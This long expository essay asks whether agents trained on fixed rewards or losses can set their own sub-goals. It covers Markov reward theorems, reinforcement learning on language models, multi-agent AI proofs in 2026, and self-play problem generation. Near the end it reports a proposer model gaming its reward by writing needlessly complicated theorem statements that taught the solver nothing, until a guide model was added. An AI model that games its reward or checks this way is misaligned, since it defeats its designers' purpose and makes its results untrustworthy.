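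Byrnes's main complaint was that the paper did not clearly separate evolution from learning within a lifetime. If evolution counts as maximising reward, the existence of humans already proves the hypothesis, which makes it trivial. If the hypothesis is about learning within a lifetime, it is substantive, but Byrnes thinks it is mostly false of animals, whose brains also learn by prediction and rely on circuits built by their genes.

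### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected to reward being a single number, or *scalar*. They would give an agent a separate number for each objective, such as safety and speed. Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose a taxi can take three routes:

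| Route | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

With a weight of w on safety and 1 − w on speed, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C scores 4. The better of A and B always scores at least 5, so C never scores highest, whatever the weight. But a passenger who wants a ride that is both tolerably safe and tolerably fast would choose C.

However, a single reward does not have to be a weighted sum. At the end of each trip, the designer could give the taxi a reward equal to the lower of its two scores, which is 4 for C and 0 for the others. The taxi would then have to keep track of both scores as it drives.

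A rule such as "safety first, with speed only to break ties" is harder to express. If the designer subtracted 1,000 points for an accident and gave at most 100 for speed, the taxi would still take an almost 10 per cent risk of an accident to get the full speed bonus. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent such a strict priority.

They also think that separate rewards make it easier to change goals, which matters to critics of fixed objectives. If the passenger is suddenly late for a flight, a taxi that has learned the safety and speed of each route separately can switch to route B at once. A taxi that has learned only a total for each route has to learn again, because the total doesn't show how much of it came from speed. Somebody still has to tell the taxi that the passenger's priorities have changed.

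An agent with a long and varied life might learn to keep such separate estimates because they help it earn a single overall reward. Vamplew and colleagues accept that something like this could happen, since evolution produced animals with many drives by selecting only for reproduction. They think it is more practical for designers to build in several objectives from the start, and safer because people can then see how the agent trades one objective against another. Much of the disagreement is therefore about engineering, since both sides think one outer criterion could produce an agent with several inner ones.

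Their evidence from biology is weaker than they suggest. They argue that an animal cannot combine hunger and pain in one signal, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a single reward can depend on the animal's condition. In Singh and colleagues' food-and-water world, the best reward was a single number that varied with both hunger and thirst. Animals may well use several signals, but that doesn't show they need more than one.

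### A task that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the reward hypothesis mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They proved that a designer who wants a learner to do a certain task cannot always find a Markov reward that makes the acceptable policies better than all the others. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action (or also on the next state).

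Suppose that Bob moves back and forth between two rooms, whatever he does. In each room he presses either a left or a right button, and Alice wants him to press the same one in both. Let x(L) be the total discounted reward that Bob collects in the first room if he always presses left there, and x(R) the total if he always presses right. Let y(L) and y(R) be the same for the second room. Nothing he does in one room affects the other, so his return is simply the sum of the two totals:

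| First room, second room | Return | What Alice wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | x(L) + y(L) | Yes |
| Right, right | x(R) + y(R) | Yes |
| Left, right | x(L) + y(R) | No |
| Right, left | x(R) + y(L) | No |

The first two returns add up to x(L) + x(R) + y(L) + y(R), and so do the last two. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, with a return of V, then the returns of the two mixed policies must also add up to 2V. Neither can be more than V, the best possible return, so both must equal V. Any reward that makes Alice's two desired policies optimal therefore makes the two mixed policies optimal as well.

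Abel and colleagues used the opposite version of this task, in which Bob must press different buttons in the two rooms. They note that the same thing happens on a grid when the task is to keep moving in one direction, whichever it is.

Such tasks are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could not express all of the sets. The more the acceptable policies differed from each other, the fewer sets Markov rewards could express. They also gave an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or establishes that none exists.

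They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer may therefore have to know which environment an agent will be in before writing its reward, which is a problem if the agent is supposed to cope with unfamiliar environments.

### Repairing the reward with memory

Alice can solve the button problem by letting Bob remember the last button he pressed. His state now consists of the room he is in and that button, and she gives him a reward of 1 for pressing the same button again and 0 for switching. "Always left" and "always right" both earn 1 on every step after the first, while the mixed policies earn nothing. The reward is still Markov because it depends only on the current state and action.

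Researchers had long used this idea. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on planning, described an algorithm that turns a problem whose rewards depend on history into an equivalent one with Markov rewards. In *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) applied a simple state-construction procedure to tasks like Alice's.

The difficulty is knowing what to remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it and has not received it yet. The robot needs to remember only one extra fact, whether a request is still unfilled, and the paper describes algorithms with which an agent can learn such facts from experience. An agent could instead remember everything, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially and passes a million after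 20 choices between left and right.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning everything that an agent observes and does, and between lotteries over histories. If the agent is to maximise an expected sum of Markov rewards, these preferences must meet five conditions:

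- Completeness: of any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if you like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, you like A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C.
- Continuity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
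- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them by some factor, but never reverses it. The factor depends only on that step.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. When they hold, every history has a utility, and the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. Alice could then reward each step by the change in utility it brings. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, because the intermediate utilities cancel. But calculating them might require remembering everything that had happened so far.

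The fifth condition removes the need for this. If it also holds, there is a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step t such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here u is the utility and t·h is the history that starts with step t and continues with h. This is the ordinary discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold.

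The button task violates the fifth condition. In the second room, left is better than right if Bob pressed left in the first room, but worse if he pressed right. Multiplying the difference in value between left and right by a number between 0 and 1 cannot reverse their order.

Some goals involving risk fail in the same way, and memory fixes them too. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5, with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. A designer who subtracts more than 2 points per unit of variance prefers the second policy, but the agent can only follow it if it remembers what it received.

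Memory does not help when a goal breaks one of the other conditions. Suppose a delivery firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its expected fuel use to 10 litres a day or less:

| Plan | Parcels | Litres |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 8 |

The firm prefers plan A to plan B because B uses too much fuel. Suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the firm must use plan C instead. Combining A with C then averages 12.5 parcels and 9 litres, while combining B with C averages 17.5 parcels and exactly 10 litres. The firm now prefers B, because it delivers more parcels and the average fuel use is acceptable. This reversal violates independence, and no reward can produce both preferences. A "safety first" preference violates continuity, because even the slightest chance of an accident makes a fast ride worse than a slow, safe one.

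The reply that such goals are incoherent, and that a rational agent should not have them, is less convincing for goals that violate completeness. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some people consider happiness and justice impossible to compare, which is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare the two cannot specify how a reward should trade one off against the other. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds another class of difficult goals, which concern what an agent could have done as well as what it did.

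These theorems answer much of the question of what a reward can express, but they barely weaken the claim that reward is enough. That claim requires only one reward that is easy to state, such as +1 per pebble, and an environment that makes it hard to earn. The theorems also assume that somebody already has preferences, so they cannot explain how a person or an agent comes to want one thing rather than another.

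### Learning that does not stop

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also criticise the habit of treating learning as a search for a solution. For example, designers have a program play millions of games of backgammon or Go, and stop training it once it plays well enough. This makes sense if a task has a best policy that an agent can find and keep. The three researchers would rather treat learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving for as long as it acts.

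KataGo's network was frozen, so it could not have adapted to the ring attack whatever its reward. Oudeyer and colleagues' robot kept learning, so its activities changed even though its reward formula stayed fixed. Some of the rigidity that critics blame on fixed rewards may therefore come from stopping training.

Researchers would need new ways to judge agents that have no final solution to reach, since they could not measure how close such an agent had come to one. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan leave open what those new measures should be. They do not want to abandon reward, but they want researchers to consider other ways of describing goals, including open-ended ones.

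Silver and colleagues would agree with much of this. Their ideal agent never stops learning either, because the world is too varied to prepare it in advance. They made the same argument against learning only from stored data. A large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts, they wrote, is unlikely to contain everything needed to build a nut harvester, and an agent that cannot act cannot find and correct the gaps in what it knows. They acknowledged that language models, which learn by predicting text that people have written, had recently been very successful, but doubted that predicting text would be enough for the full range of what people do with language.

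## 2020 to 2026: language models trained on fixed objectives

Language models were already gaining abilities that nobody had trained separately when Silver and colleagues doubted that predicting text would be enough. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was trained only to predict the next piece of a text, an objective as fixed as AlphaZero's, yet it could translate, answer questions and do simple sums.

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text with tokens y_1 to y_T, the loss is

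L = −(1/T) Σ_{t=1}^{T} log P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Suppose a chess book contains the sentence "The bishop moves diagonally", and the model has to predict the last word. If the model gives "diagonally" a probability of 0.5, the word adds −log 0.5, or 0.69, to the sum. With a probability of only 0.05, it adds 3.0. Training adjusts the model so that the words people wrote become more probable.

The formula contains nothing about arithmetic or chess, but knowing some of both helps a model reduce the loss. A model that can add will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that can't. This resembles Silver and colleagues' argument about the squirrel, with text in place of the forest. Sutskever told Patel that the training data is like "the whole world as projected by people onto text". That data includes people's reasons for trying one approach and giving up another, so a model can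 learn to handle sub-goals partly by imitation.

A model trained to imitate people learns their mistakes and much else that doesn't help it perform well. The essay *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* gives the example of a model trained on every recorded chess game. It would learn to play both well and badly, because the records include many bad players, and it would even learn which openings were fashionable in the 1960s. The records take up several gigabytes, whereas Stockfish fits in 3 or 4 megabytes, so nearly everything the model learned would be useless for winning. The essay concluded that such models would keep failing on new and difficult problems.

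By then developers had added a stage of training with a different objective, one that rewards a model for being right.

### One training step on a maths problem

In this stage, the model works on problems whose answers a verifier can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the verifier gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and training aims to maximize the average reward. For a programming problem, the verifier runs the model's code on a set of tests.

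Suppose the problem is to add up the odd numbers from 1 to 99. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can write eight different solutions. If two of them reach the correct answer, 2,500, the average reward is 0.25.

A common method called GRPO scores each solution by how far its reward is from the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards:

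A = (r − average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here is 0.43, so each correct solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. The program then raises the probability of every token in the correct solutions and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these scores. It also limits each change. With a limit of 20 per cent, if a token in a correct solution starts with a probability of 0.30, the program stops raising it in this step once it reaches 0.36.

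A model asked to add the odd numbers from 1 to 99 might pair 1 with 99, 3 with 97 and so on, or it might use the fact that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Both correct solutions get the same reward because the verifier checks only the answer. The model therefore has to find useful intermediate steps itself, as TD-Gammon did in backgammon.

But the method is wasteful. It gives every token in a correct solution the same credit, including tokens in a wrong turn that the model later abandoned. Sutskever told Patel that a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing from them until somebody grades the result. With a good value function, it could recognise after a thousand steps that an approach was hopeless and learn at once not to start that way. Samuel's checkers program had already learned from changes in its own predictions, but Sutskever said value functions did not play a prominent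 part in training language models in 2025.

If all eight solutions are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains a correct solution less than 1 per cent of the time. The 20-choice chain has the same difficulty. The method works because a model that has already learned from human text gets some problems right by chance, much as AlphaStar started with a working economy because it had imitated human games.

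DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the first widely documented case. OpenAI's o1 came out a few months earlier, but OpenAI published little about its training. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, by this kind of reinforcement learning alone, starting from a *base model* that had only learned to predict text. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from about 16 to over 70 per cent. It also began to write much longer solutions and recheck its steps, although DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer and the format.

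### Do the rewards add new abilities?

R1-Zero may have learned new ways to reason, or it may only have learned to use the base model's existing abilities more often. Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving base models and models trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

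For example, suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it solves six of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other four:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

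Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters overtook its trained version as the number of attempts grew, and led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

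Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems to check whether lucky guesses could explain this result, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. On one set of 25 problems that the base model had solved, it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24. The trained model had done so on 23 of its 25. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass every test.

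"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) tested six training algorithms and found that they gave similar results. Increasing the number of solutions per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both models were allowed many attempts. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did solve problems that its base model could not. These results suggest that most of a model's breadth comes from imitation, and that the reward mainly makes good solutions more frequent.

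The main reply has been that these training runs were too short or too narrow. In ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), published in 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed however many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the base model had been weak, and there was little or no gain on some mathematics tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training, in this case with a curriculum, can take a model beyond its base. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result.

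The distinction between gaining new abilities and using existing ones more reliably also matters less in long tasks. If a proof needs 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, the model will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95 per cent per step, it will complete the proof 36 per cent of the time. The trained model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now complete a proof that was practically impossible for it before. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's untrained network already assigned some probability to every move of a perfect game.

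### Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours

In 2026, language models wrote long proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that each step follows from the ones before. Lean thus provides an external criterion for mathematics that is as definite as checkmate in chess.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, but nobody had put the whole proof into a form a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude did this in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way. Dozens of agents did the work, with some direction from a researcher.

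In the first attempts, the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively. The researcher then moved them to a platform with a shared map of the proof, where any agent could split a statement into smaller ones and the others could look up which were ready to work on. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that this solved the problem.

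Anthropic repeated the exercise in November with 1,000 agents, no researcher directing them, and a general-purpose database instead of the special platform. A lead agent was instructed to divide the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours using a third as many output tokens as before, and the proof was one-seventh as long.

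People had already divided up part of the work. They gave the team of agents 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem. They also provided a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the earlier team had proved. The agents still had to decide how to get from one milestone to the next and how to split the work among themselves.

Anthropic ran every agent in the team on the same early version of Claude Fable 5.2, so changes in the agents' tasks during the run did not depend on further training. Each agent's next action depended on what it had just read, including the notes in the database and the results of its latest attempt. A fixed chess policy switches sub-goals in the same way, but these agents could also write down a sub-goal and pass it to another agent.

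### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents and a change of plan

The Fermat agents had a known proof to follow. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, were a harder test because nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down and reach unlimited speeds. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a fluid starting at rest can break down this way under a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof AI had found.

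OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

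OpenAI had also included some problems it considered easier, such as one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The researchers then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler solution to start from. They also had another AI system collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first launch, and putting it into Lean took another 17 hours.

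People made the largest change of plan in this run, and the researchers also chose the easier problem that became a stepping stone to the harder one. Within these limits, the agents chose what to try. They sent each other 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, and the researchers could not have planned the work in that much detail.

OpenAI moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model during this run, so the November Fermat run is the clearer example of sub-goals changing while the weights stayed fixed.

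The origin of the Navier–Stokes method is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems for months with help from several language models, including OpenAI's. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's proof followed a method similar to theirs, although OpenAI said its model had solved the Euler problem independently and by completely different means. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. If that data did help, the agents may have found less of the method on their own than it appears.

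### What happens to the argument against fixed objectives

The linking premise, that a system trained on a fixed loss cannot come to set and revise its own goals, is false for sub-goals. Claude's agents split statements into smaller ones, and groups of agents worked for days on a problem whose solution nobody had written down. A model can also change its approach within one solution, as in Patel's example of a programming model that starts with a wrong idea, goes back and tries something else.

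The loss changed between stages of training, so a defender of the premise could reply that it was not fixed. But the model did not control those changes, and training on fixed objectives still produced flexible behaviour.

The forecast in *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* has also failed, at least for mathematics. The Navier–Stokes problem was new and difficult. The essay also proposed testing models on unfamiliar games at least as complex as chess, and predicted that newer models would improve very little on them. Mathematical proofs don't settle that prediction, because the models were trained on a great deal of mathematics.

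These results support fixed objectives more than they support AlphaZero's recipe. AlphaZero started with the rules and random moves, while a language model starts with an enormous record of people pursuing goals. If Yue and colleagues are right about what rewards add, the habit of setting sub-goals probably came largely from that record. We can't tell from these results whether a system could develop that habit through self-play alone.

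People also still set the final goals. OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes because they were prompted to, whereas mathematicians care about the problem without being asked. What such agents choose to do without a task and whether training teaches them to care about the problem or only about passing the check are separate questions.

### Work that no program can check

Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether people will understand it. In August 2026, a language model produced a proof for Buckmaster and Alpöge's result on the Euler equations. Lean accepted the proof, but Buckmaster found it horrendous to read, and he and Alpöge spent about two weeks trying to understand it and make it readable. The two mathematicians were in a hurry, and other models may write better. Still, one would expect this sort of gap if training rewards correct answers and has no comparable test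 for what readers need.

Sutskever made a broader version of this objection in the November 2025 interview. He said that models did very well on hard tests but made strange mistakes in ordinary work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. His main explanation was that developers choose training problems that resemble the tests they want to look good on, and that what a model learns from those problems carries over poorly to other work.

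Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career, and Sutskever thought the models were like the first, but even more extreme.

The comparison might be unfair, since people don't start from nothing either. Evolution could have prepared us for seeing and moving, which would help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever accepted this for driving but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped us for them. We still learn both from far less data than models need, so he concluded that people probably have a better way of learning.

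The proofs of 2026 do not refute Sutskever's complaint, which was about how much training models need and how far the results transfer. They show what models can achieve with a definite criterion and a great deal of computing power. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all its problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. A developer can afford this when a single proof is worth so much and a program can check it. It is harder to see how to use the same computing power to compose a beautiful chess problem, since more attempts help little without a way to pick the best.

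Sutskever thinks people have a built-in way of judging how well they are doing. A teenager learning to drive can feel when they are driving badly, without an examiner scoring every turn. He also described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. He could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Emotions may therefore be part of a value function that evolution partly fixed in advance.

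If so, the missing part could be a better internal judge, or value function, and a fixed outer objective might still produce one. Sutskever thought a model might even learn one from predicting text, though he was not sure. He also said that a model without a value function can learn anything that a model with one can, only more slowly.

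## 2017 to 2026: agents that write their own training problems

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers works only with problems that a model solves on some attempts but not others. People usually supply the problems, and suitable ones get harder to find as models improve. In *asymmetric self-play*, a proposer agent writes problems for a solver agent. The designers still fix both reward formulas, but the proposer decides what to work on next, which critics of fixed objectives say a trained system cannot do.

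### Setting a task by doing it

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues had a proposer and a solver take turns controlling the same body in a simulated world. The proposer sets a task by carrying it out, for example by walking through a maze and switching off a light. In one version, the solver then takes over and has to put everything back as it was. In the other, the program resets the maze and the solver has to reach the state where the proposer stopped. Resetting guarantees that the task is possible, because the proposer has already done it from the same starting point.

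If the proposer takes t_P steps and the solver takes t_S, their rewards (leaving out a scaling constant) are

solver: −t_S

proposer: max(0, t_S − t_P)

Suppose the two agents share a limit of 80 steps. If the proposer sets a task in 6 steps and the solver needs 20, the proposer's reward is 14. Once the solver can also do it in 6, the proposer gets nothing and has to find another task to be rewarded again. If the solver fails, the program counts all the remaining steps as the solver's time, t_S. A 6-step task that the solver can't do gives the proposer 74 − 6 = 68, while a 30-step task gives only 50 − 30 = 20. The proposer gets the most reward from the shortest tasks that the solver can't yet do, which are likely to be only just beyond its ability.

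Sukhbaatar and colleagues also analysed this setup in a simple world with a finite number of states and no randomness. They showed that if neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the solver must know the fastest route between any two states. Suppose the solver were slow on some task. If the proposer sometimes set that task, the solver could gain by speeding up; otherwise, the proposer could gain by doing the task the fast way and then setting it for the solver.

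In a maze with a light switch, a door and a switch that opened the door, the proposer learned to set tasks that involved one object, then two, then three. A proposer that acted at random never used more than one. The solver later had to reach a flag behind the closed door, starting in the dark, and learned this much faster than an agent without the earlier practice. This comparison counts only attempts at reaching the flag, not the earlier practice. The benefit shrank when the practice tasks were less like the flag task, for instance when they rarely required turning on the light.

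### Worlds that a program generates

A proposer that has to perform its own tasks cannot change the environment they take place in. POET, a 2019 system that Lehman and Stanley built with Rui Wang and Jeff Clune, generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it regularly tested walkers from one course on another. Some walkers eventually crossed courses that walkers trained on those courses from the start could not. The robots in novelty search similarly reached the goal by way of places far from it.

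DeepMind's XLand did this on a much larger scale. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that generates three-dimensional landscapes with ramps, coloured objects and up to three players. The program also builds each player's goal from a few simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. A player gets a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is met, up to 900. The agent receives its goal as an input but cannot see its reward, so it has to judge from the picture whether it has succeeded.

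Most randomly chosen tasks would be too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Before training on a task, the program runs the agent ten times and a player that acts at random ten times. It keeps the task only if the agent rarely scores highly but usually beats the random player, and the random player does badly. The program also adjusts the thresholds for these tests during training. In one experiment, removing this filter cut the agent's score on its weaker tasks by about 65 per cent.

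The researchers tested the final agent on 11,746 combinations of landscape, game and opponents that they had kept out of training. It earned some reward on 95 per cent of them, and the rest were impossible even for a person. This measure is generous because one successful step out of 900 is enough. The agent's median score was 112 per cent of a benchmark based on the best mixture of earlier agents. The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand that the agent had never seen in training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. It averaged at least 65 per cent of the best possible score on these.

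AlphaZero could not play shogi with its chess network, so this was a gain in generality. The agent also changed its approach within a task. In one case it had to place a black pyramid either on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere, among other alternatives. It first aimed for the floor, then saw the sphere and took the pyramid there. In another, it rearranged three cubes for almost a minute until they satisfied the goal, and then stopped. Some of this flexibility came from the designers, who had built the network to estimate the value of each alternative in a goal. And every goal in XLand, including those in the handwritten tasks, combines the same few relations between the same kinds of objects.

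### Absolute Zero: problems in the form of programs

A language model can write problems about almost anything, but training on them requires a way to determine the correct answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by having the model write short Python programs, which can be run to see what they do. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output, with one of the three hidden.

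Suppose the program sorts a list and then drops the first item. With the input [3, 1, 2], the output is [2, 3]. The solver might have to predict the output from the program and the input. It might have to find an input that produces [2, 3], and [0, 2, 3] would also be correct. Or it might see several inputs and outputs with a short description and have to write a program that also works on examples it has not seen.

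One model plays both roles. For the simplest kind of problem, training goes like this:

1. As proposer, the model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different program and an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The problem is valid only if there are no errors and both runs give the same output. The system also rejects programs that use certain packages that could do damage.
3. As solver, the model tries several times to predict the output.
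4. Python checks each answer. A correct one earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and one in the wrong format −1.
5. The proposer earns a reward that depends on s, the share of attempts that succeeded.
6. The program updates the model on both sets of rewards and starts again.

The proposer's reward is 1 − s, except that it is 0 when s is 0 or 1:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
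| 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 in 8 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as favouring moderately difficult problems, but it is highest for problems that the solver can only just solve. They would ideally reward the proposer for how much the solver improves, like the learning-progress rewards in earlier curiosity research. Difficulty is easier to measure than improvement, but the solver can fail to learn anything from a difficult problem.

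The method worked well on tests that people had written. It raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, already specialised in code, from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent across mathematics and programming. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. The self-trained model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although all of its practice was on programs. Models trained on human-written programming problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

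"Absolute zero" refers to the training problems. People supplied only one, a program that returns its input. But the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and the gains depended on this starting point. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points. The tests also allowed only one answer per problem, so the results don't show whether the model gained new abilities or came to use existing ones more reliably, the distinction Yue and colleagues tried to draw.

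### Hard problems that teach nothing

In practice, loops of this design tend to stall, even though nothing obviously limits how far the model can improve, since better solvers should lead to better problems. To find out why they stall, Bailey, Wen and colleagues ran one for much longer than earlier researchers had (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026).

The solver had 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean, mostly from human mathematics problems ranging from school to undergraduate level. The starting model was DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 7 billion parameters. For each theorem that the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one as practice. The solver then made eight attempts at every theorem, including the new ones.

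When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer learned to write needlessly complicated statements. The share that ended in a long list of alternatives ("A or B or C") rose to over 80 per cent, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original theorems, and the proposer's conclusions became nearly ten times as long. Such a list can make a statement hard because the solver has to work out which alternative to prove, but the proof may not help with the original theorem. The solver could prove many of these statements, so it had more training material than before, but the extra material did not help it prove the original theorems.

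Bailey and colleagues dealt with this by adding a third role, a guide. The guide is a copy of the starting model that does not train during the run. It gives each practice problem a score from 0 to 5 for relevance to the original theorem, from 0 to 4 for the complexity of its conclusion, and 0 or 1 for unnecessary assumptions. The combined score is

guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

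The guide score is never negative, and it is zero if the complexity is 3 or 4. The program multiplies the guide score by a difficulty score like the one in Absolute Zero. The difficulty score is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent. For example, a directly useful lemma with a fairly simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions might get a guide score of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 6 × 7/8 = 5.25, before the program rescales the rewards. An equally relevant statement with several unrelated alternatives gets zero.

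### How much the guide helped

Plain reinforcement learning on the original theorems left 1,346 of them unproved after 4 million attempts. The system with the guide proved almost 10 per cent of these, though it made about 8 million attempts. To compare the methods over a longer period, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and estimated the level at which it would flatten out. They report that this level was 7 per cent higher with the guide than with plain reinforcement learning.

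They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

- Without the guide, the estimated ceiling fell from 67.1 to 65.5 per cent of the theorems.
- With a proposer that did not learn, the system did worse than this but still better than plain reinforcement learning. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem that this proposer could write.
- With a proposer that neither saw the unsolved theorems nor had a guide, the practice problems were difficult but useless, and the system did no better than plain reinforcement learning.

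So most of the benefit seems to come from aiming the practice at particular theorems. The estimated ceilings vary by about 1.1 per cent depending on which data points are fitted, so the guide's 1.6-point gain is not much larger than the uncertainty. Better evidence for the guide is that the system with it was ahead throughout the run and its proposer kept writing short, simple statements.

The solver can also stall training. With one standard training algorithm, its attempts at each problem became so alike that nearly all of them succeeded or nearly all failed. The proposer gets no reward for problems at either extreme, so it stopped learning, and the system did no better than that algorithm alone.

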